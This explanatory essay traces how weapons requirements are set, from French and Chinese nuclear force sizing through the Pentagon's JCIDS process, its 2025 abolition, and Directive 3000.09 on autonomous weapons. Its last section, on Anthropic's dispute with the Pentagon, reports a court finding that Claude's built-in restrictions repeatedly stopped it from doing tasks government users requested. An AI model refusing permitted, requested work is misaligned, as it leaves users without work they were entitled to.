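In France the president set the standard. Charles de Gaulle told his ministers in January 1963 that the nuclear force would make it possible to kill as many Russians as there were French people. He reasoned that the most the Soviet Union could gain from a war was France itself, so it would not accept a loss of the same size. His military instructions of December 1961 had called for destroying about half of the Soviet economy's capacity to function. French writers on strategy usually thought this meant attacking 20 to 40 cities.

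By the 1970s French officials were calling this "sufficiency". France did not try to match Soviet numbers or plan to destroy Soviet missiles, so its requirement did not have to rise when the Soviet Union built more. It could still rise if Soviet defences improved, which was a main reason France developed missiles with several warheads.

For years the force fell well short of the standard. In the mid-1960s it consisted of 36 Mirage bombers, each with one bomb of about 60 kilotons. One French strategist estimated that by 1970 France had an even chance of killing 14 to 18 million people, about a third of the number that de Gaulle's comparison required. The force came close to the standard only around 1981, when France had 118 strategic warheads totaling 84 megatons. This history is only weak evidence that the standard determined the size of the force. France built what it could afford, and the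 demanding standard gave it a reason to keep building.

In France, the air force operated the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, the navy had the missile submarines, and the army received short-range missiles. De Gaulle approved a large tactical programme partly to restore the army's morale after the war in Algeria, the kind of motive Allison and Halperin would expect. But the French stockpile peaked at only about 540 warheads in the early 1990s, and in 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy set a ceiling of 300. Sharing the nuclear mission among services can therefore add weapons without leading to an arsenal on the American scale.

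### China's small force and its expansion

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, political scientists who studied Chinese military writings, argued in 2010 that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear threats. A few missiles that could survive an attack seemed enough for that. Party leaders kept control of nuclear strategy and gave officers little freedom to develop their own plans. The missile force handled most of the nuclear mission, since the navy's only early missile submarine was barely operational.

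The stockpile then grew quickly. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. One explanation is that Chinese leaders adopted a more ambitious strategy, perhaps to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. Another is that they kept the old aim but found it harder to achieve, because the United States had better missile defences and more accurate weapons.

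The same aim can require very different forces. Suppose China wants ten warheads to reach their targets after an American first strike. If half of its warheads survive and all the survivors get through, it needs 20. If only a tenth survive and a fifth of those get through, it needs 500. These figures are invented, but they show that a rule based on retaliation keeps a force small only while a large enough share of its warheads can survive and reach their targets.

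Bureaucratic interest could also have contributed. China's missile force became a full service, the Rocket Force, at the end of 2015, a few years before satellite images revealed the new silo fields. The timing fits a bureaucratic explanation, but outsiders have no Chinese equivalent of the SIOP histories or the BDM interviews, so they can't tell whether the Rocket Force asked for the silos or Xi Jinping ordered them.

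### What five countries can separate

| Country | Largest stockpile (approximate) | Planned to destroy a rival's nuclear forces | Ally with a much larger arsenal | Services with long-range nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,000 | Yes | No | Air Force, Navy |
| Soviet Union | 40,000 | Yes | No | Missile forces, navy, air force |
| Britain | 500 | Not in its national plan | Yes | Air force, then mainly navy |
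| France | 540 | No | Yes | Air force, navy |
| China | More than 600 | Not with its early force | Not after about 1960 | Mainly missile forces |

Lack of money helps explain the size of the British and French forces, and of China's early one. It does not explain why the Soviet Union, with a much smaller economy than the United States, built a larger arsenal, or why China kept only about 200 warheads for years after becoming the world's second-largest economy. Alliance protection explains Britain's force best. It explains France's less well, because de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for Europe, and it does not explain China's at all.

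Differences in doctrine match the differences in arsenal size most closely. The two countries that set out to destroy each other's nuclear forces built tens of thousands of weapons, and the three that mainly threatened retaliation built hundreds. But a government that can afford only a small force has a good reason to adopt a doctrine that requires only a small force. French officials admitted that they lacked the means to match the superpowers, and British officials adjusted their criteria to the submarines they had. China is better evidence that doctrine can limit a force, because it kept its force small after it could afford a larger one.

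Firm political control lowers weapons requirements only if the leaders want them lower. It helped keep requirements down in France and China, where leaders set the aim themselves. Under Brezhnev it was absent, which left Soviet factories with few limits. But Eisenhower was firmly in charge when the American stockpile grew fastest, and he wanted an overwhelming threat.

Competition between services could even hold requirements down. In the 1950s it led the US Navy to propose a much smaller nuclear force than SAC's. Friedman and colleagues argue that such criticism faded in the 1960s, when the Navy and Air Force stopped attacking each other's weapons and began to defend the need for bombers, land-based missiles and submarines together.

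Five countries are too few to separate all these causes, and they did not act independently of one another. British plans relied on American forces, Soviet designers copied American missiles, and China's planners had to account for both superpowers. Changes within one country over a short time are better evidence because most other conditions stay the same. British ministers cut the requirement from 40 cities to 15 though the Soviet threat had not fallen, and the American targeting review that began in 1989 is a similar case. But the rival mattered too, since Moscow's new defences made Polaris less effective.

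## 1986 to 2026: how the Pentagon writes requirements for other weapons

Planners who buy tanks, ships or software have no target list from which to calculate how many they need. Each military service decides what it lacks, and for years a council with a general or admiral from each service had to approve the more expensive requests. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 laid the groundwork for this council. Congress passed the act after the services had worked badly together in the Iran hostage rescue of 1980 and the invasion of Grenada in 1983. It strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and gave him a deputy, the vice chairman, who leads the council, called the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC). Congress wrote the JROC into law in 1996, according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

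Requirements still mostly grew out of each service's own plans. In 2002 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld complained that the system "continues to require things that ought not to be required". The next year the Pentagon introduced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), under which officers were supposed to identify what the whole force needed before considering new weapons.

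### The route to approval

Two audits, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) and GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021), describe how a proposal moved through JCIDS:

1. A sponsor, usually one of the services, studied where its forces fell short. This could take a year or more.
2. The sponsor described the gap and possible remedies in an initial capabilities document.
3. A Joint Staff officer known as the gatekeeper decided how much joint review the document needed and which review board should lead it. Other offices, including the Pentagon's cost analysts and weapons testers, sent comments, and the sponsor revised the document to satisfy them.
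4. The JROC validated, or approved, the document if the weapon was likely to be expensive. A comparison of possible solutions followed.
5. The sponsor chose one solution and wrote a capability development document, which stated how well the weapon had to perform, how many the service needed and by when. This went through the same review before full development began.

The gatekeeper could send back an incomplete document, and the boards could recommend changes, but only the JROC could refuse a major proposal. Most boards had 12 or fewer staff, while Army and Air Force officials each reported several hundred people working on requirements. Some board members told GAO that they lacked the expertise to judge a proposal's cost or technical feasibility. The JROC's members also came from the services whose proposals they judged. Each member would later need the others' votes, which gave them a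 reason to be lenient with one another, although GAO did not test whether they were.

GAO's 2008 audit covered proposals submitted since 2003. Of 90 initial documents, 60 came from a single service and only 12 from the combatant commands, which plan and fight wars. Of 203 initial and development documents combined, the JROC had validated 140, 57 were still under review, and 6 were inactive because their sponsors had not resubmitted them. GAO found no proposal that had completed the process and been refused.

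An approval rate that high might mean that the council approved whatever it received, or that reviewers improved weak proposals before the vote. A Joint Staff representative told GAO that some proposals went back to their sponsors for better analysis. GAO's cost and funding figures are stronger evidence that the process did little to limit demand. In 2000 the Pentagon's major programmes needed another $403 billion to finish, about four times that year's funding for weapons. By 2007 they needed $927 billion, almost six times that year's funding. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had created real needs, but the council had no method for ranking proposals, so it could not say which needs should wait.

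The JROC did sometimes hold a requirement down. Special operations commanders wanted a planned Navy transport ship to be able to land a V-22, a large tilt-rotor aircraft. That would have required a major redesign and delayed the ship by several years. The council agreed that the need was valid but approved the ship without that capability. In another case, a review board noticed that the Navy and Air Force needed similar aircraft landing systems and combined them in one proposal. But the Army and Air Force developed two similar drones, the Warrior and the Predator, under separate contracts with the same company.

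Approval was also slow, averaging 319 days for an initial document and 242 for a development document. A weapon that needed both would have spent about a year and a half in joint review. The Army bypassed the system to get a $2 billion satellite communications network to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The troops got better equipment, but the programme did not get the oversight that one of its size normally receives.

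In 2018 the Joint Staff changed the process on orders from Congress. Until then the JROC had reviewed every major programme because of its cost. After the change it reviewed development documents only if they contained a "joint performance requirement", one that affected several services or their ability to work together. Service chiefs could approve the rest themselves. For its 2021 audit GAO examined 12 documents from before and after the change, and none had completed review within the 103 days suggested in official guidance. GAO could not tell whether the change had sped up reviews overall, because the Joint Staff's database was unreliable. Opening an old document could reset its approval date, and the database listed one Army programme as approved after about 800 days although the Army had withdrawn it.

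### Future Combat Systems

The Army's Future Combat Systems shows how requirements can grow until a programme fails. Around 2000 the Army set out to replace heavy armoured units with lighter ones that it could fly to a war within days. Its main tank weighed about 70 tons, and it wanted combat vehicles of less than 20, light enough for a C-130 transport aircraft to carry. Crews would rely on sensors, drones, robots and a shared network to find the enemy first, so they would need less armour. Full development began in 2003, before most of the technology was ready.

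Roadside bombs in Iraq then killed soldiers in much heavier vehicles. The Army added armour, and the planned vehicles grew to nearly 30 tons, too heavy for a C-130 to carry ready for combat. The software estimate nearly tripled, from about 34 million lines of code to 95 million. By 2006 the Army's cost estimate had risen from $91 billion to about $161 billion. In its 2009 assessment, GAO named the programme as one of two that posed a significant cost risk, Rutherford reported in the Defense Daily article *GAO*. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles that year, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion.

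The extra armour does not meet the first test for a ratchet, that a requirement rises without a change in the threat, because the bombs were a new and deadly threat. The Army's mistake was to keep its other demands as the armour grew heavier. It could have given up air transport by C-130 in 2004 and designed a heavier vehicle from the start, or kept the weight limit and bought a few light vehicles for missions that did not need much armour.

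Changes to requirements after development had begun also harmed other programmes, and a single approval at the beginning does little to prevent such changes. In 2008, GAO listed them among the causes of rising costs, according to Defense Industry Daily. The service chiefs told GAO in 2015 that the acquisition staff often added or changed requirements after the services had handed them over.

### Four brakes on a programme

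**Independent cost estimates.** A service that wants a weapon has a reason to underestimate its cost. GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* found that the estimates the services gave the JROC in fiscal 2010 were often unreliable, and that most had not properly examined what would happen if their assumptions were wrong. The Pentagon therefore has its own cost analysts, who do not work for the services. In 2006 they estimated that Future Combat Systems would cost between $203 billion and $234 billion, at least a quarter more than the Army's figure. The warning was good, but the Army kept its own estimate, and the programme continued for three more years until a defence secretary acted.

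The **Nunn-McCurdy rule**, a law from the early 1980s, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapon's unit cost rises too far. A rise of 25 percent over the current baseline, or 50 percent over the original one, is a "critical" breach. The secretary of defense must then end the programme or certify, among other things, that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III missile, had a critical breach in January 2024. The Pentagon certified the programme that July and began restructuring it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts Sentinel's estimated cost at more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion above the first estimate.

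Nunn-McCurdy does little to limit how many weapons a service buys, because it measures the cost per weapon. That figure includes development, which costs the same however many the service buys. If a weapon costs $10 billion to develop and $50 million apiece to build, buying 200 instead of 100 lowers the cost per weapon from $150 million to $100 million.

| Number bought | Total cost | Cost per weapon | Change from the plan |
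|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $12.5 billion | $250 million | Up 67% |
| 100 (the plan) | $15 billion | $150 million | |
| 200 | $20 billion | $100 million | Down 33% |

Halving the order saves $2.5 billion but causes a critical breach. Doubling it adds $5 billion to the cost, yet makes the programme look more efficient. A manager who fears a breach therefore has a reason to defend a large requirement.

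**Operational testing.** In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. Congress created an independent office to oversee these tests in 1983, after failures that included the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). In 1985, after operational tests, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. Testing can show that a weapon doesn't work as required, but not that the requirement was sensible.

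**Congressional control of funds.** Congress can refuse to fund a weapon the Pentagon has approved, and it can also raise a purchase above the stated requirement. For fiscal 2027 the Army asked for $840 million for the XM30, a new infantry fighting vehicle. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $320 million because the request was "early to need", according to a review of weapons funding by the Congressional Research Service. The same committee proposed $1.55 billion for the E-7A, a radar aircraft the Pentagon had not asked for. Neither proposal was final law.

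The four brakes mostly apply after a requirement has become a programme. By then, GAO found in 2008, the service has set aside money and built support for the weapon. The budget process adds pressure to commit funds quickly, because officials who wait may lose them to another programme. GAO reported in 2026 that the Navy had ordered six Constellation-class frigates, worth more than $3.4 billion, before it finished the basic and functional design. The Navy stopped work on four of them in November 2025.

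### The end of JCIDS

On 20 August 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Joint Staff to shut down JCIDS. The public version of the order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November, by which time the administration had renamed the department. The order requires the JROC to stop validating the services' own requirements "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The council now ranks "key operational problems" each year, meaning military tasks that the joint force cannot yet do well enough.

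Three new arrangements connect that ranking to money. A board led by the vice chairman and the deputy secretary selects problems for analysis and recommends what to fund. A second group, run by the Pentagon's research and acquisition officials, explains the problems to companies and organises experiments with possible solutions. The money comes from a reserve that cost analysts hold back from the services' budgets, starting with fiscal 2027. The changes could address one of GAO's main complaints about JCIDS, that nobody ranked needs or matched them to funds. In January, Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the Pentagon had formally put the new system into effect.

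| | JCIDS, 2003 to 2018 | JCIDS, 2018 to 2025 | Since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes most requirements | The services | The services | The services |
| Who approves one service's major weapon | The JROC | The service chief, unless it has joint performance requirements | The service, unless the law requires joint approval |
| Time for joint review | 8 to 10 months on average in 2003 to 2008 | 103 days in guidance | 15 days in the order |

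The services had already regained much of their authority over requirements in 2018, before the change that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* described as returning requirements to them after 22 years. The 15-day limit is a bigger change, though the Joint Staff had missed its 103-day target in every case GAO sampled. The Joint Staff now has far fewer documents to review, which should help it meet the new limit.

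Congress put much of this into law in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* says the act ends the JROC's "bureaucratic validation of service requirements". It also creates portfolio acquisition executives, who manage groups of related programmes and can move effort between them. The act exempts smaller programmes from some regulations, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*. The changes had support from both parties, and the committee's Democrats also called for cutting red tape in their *Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). By July 2026 some lawmakers worried that the Pentagon was not using its new freedoms, and a Senate bill proposed measures to hold it to the reforms, as Field (2026) reported in *Reading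 through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

### Did the old process inflate requirements or restrain them?

Reformers think JCIDS did real harm. Sankar recalled with approval that Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had advised the new administration to "burn it down". In an opinion article, Greenwalt (2025) called the system "baroque machinery" and thought that ending it could matter as much as Goldwater-Nichols. Reformers believe that a long review encourages every office to add demands until only an elaborate and expensive weapon can meet them, and that the technology is old by the time the weapon arrives.

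GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) supports part of this. It covers 104 of the costliest programmes and lists "overly prescriptive requirements" as one cause of delay. Major programmes are now expected to take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. But this does not show that joint reviewers wrote the excessive requirements. The services drafted most of them, and the JROC rejected an addition to the requirements for the Navy's transport ship. Sponsors also told GAO in 2021 that other offices' comments had improved their documents. The evidence that JCIDS was slow is much stronger than the evidence that it made requirements larger.

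Critics worry that people outside a service will lose a chance to question its requests. A service official who had read the order asked Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The worry is reasonable, but the JROC had seldom used its power to refuse. The more likely problem is undetected duplication, since a service reviewing its own proposal may not know that another is building something similar. The new board can recommend changing or ending one service's requirement, but only "by exception", and the order forbids new layers of review that might slow fielding.

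### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered large cuts at the office that oversees operational testing. He said an internal review had found redundant work there that slowed weapons delivery, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office had only 82 civilians on staff, so most of that saving could not have come from salaries.

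Sources differ on the size of the cut. The Office of Senator Warren (2026), a critic of the decision, cites a drop from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. A staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. By GAO's figures, the office has recovered some posts but still has about half as many as before the order. It also lost its senior civilian executives, who had dealt with the generals and admirals running weapons programmes on more equal terms.

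The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to follow, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They have an interest in defending their office, but their claim about workload is easy to check. The cut to the office removes more scrutiny than the end of JCIDS does, because independent tests produce evidence that a weapon's sponsor cannot simply revise.

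### How AI projects start

Many AI projects would have avoided the full JCIDS process even if the Pentagon had kept it. In March 2025 Hegseth made the software acquisition pathway the preferred route for developing weapons software. Programmes on this route use short requirements documents and agreements with the software's future users. Developers release a working version, watch how people use it and then decide what to add. This suits AI because neither developers nor users can predict exactly what a new model will do well. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself may need a separate senior review.

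The other common route is the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and equipment that a service hopes to have ready within five years. These programmes are generally exempt from the ordinary requirements rules. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology when they entered. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026. Some of the office's staff told GAO they feared the services could use the route to avoid certain tests.

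One of the clearest failures on the fast route is the Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System. After three attempts since 2018, the Army had nearly 10,000 headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and were going into storage. Slow programmes fail too, and the Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before cancelling it in April 2026. GAO recommends a middle course based on the practices of successful companies, which review each product at least every six months and spend the most only after they have a design that works. A programme run that way would have more chances to drop a bad requirement than programmes had under JCIDS. GAO found that most of the Pentagon's programmes do not fully follow these practices.

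Congress may also find AI spending harder to control than spending on ships or aircraft. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for part of its AI money, like much of its drone money, through a special budget bill instead of the regular defence appropriation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the last such law funded some broad purposes without the usual explanation of which budget lines the money belonged to. Even the Pentagon's own research and engineering office estimates that it knows of only 70 to 80 percent of what the services are developing in AI and several other advanced fields, according to The Washington Times (2026). The services opposed giving that office control over their technology budgets, arguing that this would cause delays and reduce their autonomy.

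## 2012 to 2026: the rules on autonomous weapons

The fast routes for software and prototypes skip most joint review, but they keep one check on weapons that can choose their own targets. The Pentagon created this check in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before a service starts full development and again before troops use them. The rule covers middle-tier programmes and prototypes as well as major weapons.

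Directive 3000.09 can only delay or stop a particular weapon. It doesn't limit how many autonomous weapons a service may buy or how much autonomy they may have. By contrast, McNamara capped the number of Minuteman missiles, and Butler struck targets off a list. Pressure to use more autonomy is as old as the directive. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which was writing about the directive's first version.

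### What the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track targets, suggest them to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

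A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, so a missile that a soldier fires at one is semi-autonomous. A missile that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and a commander can exercise judgment before launch by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. It therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack.

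Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement from one official that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The text does not require this. The official may have been describing how American forces operate, or may have counted the person who launches the weapon.

One argument for leaving the standard vague is that no single fixed rule would suit every weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to react and fires at objects over open water, while a drone hunting vehicles near a village needs much closer control. But reviewers can't measure a weapon against the word "appropriate" the way nuclear planners measured a plan against a 90 percent damage standard, so the outcome of a review depends heavily on who the reviewers are.

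### Testing without a pass mark

The testing duties apply whatever route a programme takes. Developers must check the hardware and software, test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request instructions. If developers change the weapon after the first operational tests, they must retest it to confirm that critical safety features still work.

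The directive tells the Pentagon's research and engineering office to oversee minimum thresholds for reliability, but it doesn't give any. A strict threshold would take a lot of testing. Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong thing in fewer than a share p of its engagements. If every trial succeeds, the number of trials they need is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1 in 100, this comes to about 300 trials, and for 1 in 1,000, about 3,000. The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble real combat. A large software update could force testers to start again. Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, and the directive encourages it, but a simulated enemy is limited to the tactics its programmers thought of.

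The independent test office approves operational test plans only for major programmes and others under its oversight. Most middle-tier efforts are excluded, and the service that wants the weapon tests it with little outside checking. The directive is also partly out of date, since it requires developers to follow the manual of the now defunct JCIDS when they design safety features.

### One drone in the flow chart

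Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone. A soldier marks a box ten kilometres wide on a map and launches it. For up to 40 minutes the drone looks for one model of enemy tank, and it dives onto the first one it recognises. The 2023 directive has a flow chart for deciding whether such a weapon needs senior review. It asks four questions:

1. Has an earlier review covered the weapon, or will troops use it only as a semi-autonomous one? No. The drone is new, and the soldier has chosen a model of tank rather than particular tanks.
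2. Does it defend a base or vehicle with people in it against sudden or massed attack, firing only at objects and under an operator's supervision? No. It is for attack.
3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at objects and under supervision? No.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects? No. It carries an explosive.

The drone therefore needs senior review. Before full development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs check seven points, including whether the design leaves room for human judgment, whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials look for evidence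 that the safety features work, that testing was realistic and that operators understand the weapon. The Army may not field the drone if they refuse approval.

A working group supports the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group's job was to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials, who still made the decision.

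Small changes to the drone would change the answer:

| Version of the drone | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only a tank the soldier picks on a screen | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Attacks tanks in one formation the soldier has chosen | No | The formation is a specific group |
| Searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes | Autonomous |
| Can switch between picking and searching | Yes | One of its modes is autonomous |
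| Shoots down drones in a massed attack on a staffed base, while a soldier supervises | No | Local defence |
| Approved for deserts, then retrained to find trucks in cities | Yes | New targets and surroundings |

The first and third versions could be the same aircraft with different software. The Army could avoid the review by having a soldier confirm each tank, so the rule gives a service some reason to keep a person in the decision, but also a reason to describe a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous. Some homing missiles lock onto a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if troops use tactics that make it likely the missile will detect only the chosen targets, so the classification depends on how troops are expected to behave. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. The directive does call for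 a written record of why a weapon is exempt, and commanders must get approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that would need review.

### Exemptions and the waiver

The exemption for local defence exists because when dozens of missiles or drones approach at once, nobody has time to approve each shot, and waiting could kill people on the base or ship. The 2012 version covered only the defence of crewed platforms and installations. In 2023 the Pentagon added weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where a delay risks equipment rather than crews. An official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change" in the Department of Defense's account of it. That is fair for most weapons, but the addition removed some from senior review.

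In urgent cases a service may be able to skip the senior review. Any of the four officials who conduct these reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver for "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or say when a waiver expires. The testing requirements and the law of war still apply under a waiver. A provision like this is sensible because troops under a new kind of attack may need a weapon within weeks. But acting quickly can reduce oversight, as it did with the Army's satellite network for Iraq and Afghanistan.

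### Whether any weapon has gone through review

In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that it had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that it was still unclear whether any weapon had undergone one since. Lawfare quotes the Congressional Research Service as also saying that no weapon had been required to undergo the review as of 2019, and found no evidence that this had changed. When the Associated Press asked in November 2023 whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, a spokeswoman would not say.

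The record may be empty because the rule was a very effective deterrent, and services kept operators in control of target selection to avoid facing three senior officials. Or the technology may not have been good enough for anyone to propose such a weapon. Services may also have classified borderline weapons as exempt. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell which explanation is right, because the written records of exemptions are not public. The 2023 rewrite may bring more applications. One person quoted by Breaking Defense thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", since they would now know what criteria they had to satisfy.

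In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress required yearly reports to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. LawAI, a legal research group, covers this waiver policy in its commentary on the act's AI provisions. The notification requirement doesn't let Congress veto waivers, but it makes it harder for them to become routine unnoticed.

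In October 2026, GAO reported on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once troops had it. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and GAO did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09. But the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, from which the six developed, and to be monitored after fielding. Weapons reviewers have reason to ask about both requirements if developers of other AI systems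 are unsure about them.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and requires an annual review after that "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The update must fit the memorandum's four policies: faster adoption of AI, use of commercial models from several suppliers, assurance that the systems work, and accountability of commanders.

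These policies are in tension. The first tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a senior review that takes months could count as one. The third requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which is close to what the senior reviewers already check. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the memorandum shifts the priority from governance to speed. Hegseth's remarks at SpaceX in January support that reading. He said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons and thinks the existing text can accommodate new technology. Commanders have a strong motive to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops.

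No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or may have issued the update without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so part of the new policy could be secret even if the directive is released.

While the update was due, two papers proposed different changes to the definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes counting software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This reflects how forces now fight, since a person who presses a button may only be confirming what software chose. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the current definitions but keeping their structure.

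The choice could matter more than any change to the review itself. If the Pentagon adopted the wider definition without changing the rest of the directive, targeting software such as Maven might need senior approval, both initially and after substantial changes to its algorithms. This would be very difficult for developers who update software every few weeks, and officials might respond by adding exemptions. A narrower update would keep the review manageable but leave more of the software outside it.

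### A supplier's terms as a brake

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to relax contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The directive doesn't ban lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that leading AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude.

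The Pentagon had practical grounds for concern, because a commander who has planned an operation around software can't easily replace it halfway through. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing military operation abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports both points from the appeals court's opinion.

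Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Decision | For Anthropic, by Judge Rita Lin | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Was Claude a security risk? | Not a meaningful one | Yes, with "ample support" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To retaliate unlawfully | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
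| Effect | Blocks the wider measures against the company | Leaves in place an exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law |

Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026) and punished it for "arrogance" (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). The measures she blocked included an order for federal agencies to cut ties with the company and a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with it. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The Washington case was narrower, and the majority there held that the president and the secretary were the ones to balance the competing risks. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

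Of Anthropic's two limits, the one based on reliability is like a crane's load rating, which the maker is well placed to set. The limit on surveillance is a judgment about what the government ought to do, and in a democracy voters, legislators and courts normally make such judgments. The Pentagon can fairly object to a company making that judgment for it. Anthropic can reply that nobody is obliged to sell a product for every lawful use, and Lin accepted in the ruling that a supplier may refuse.

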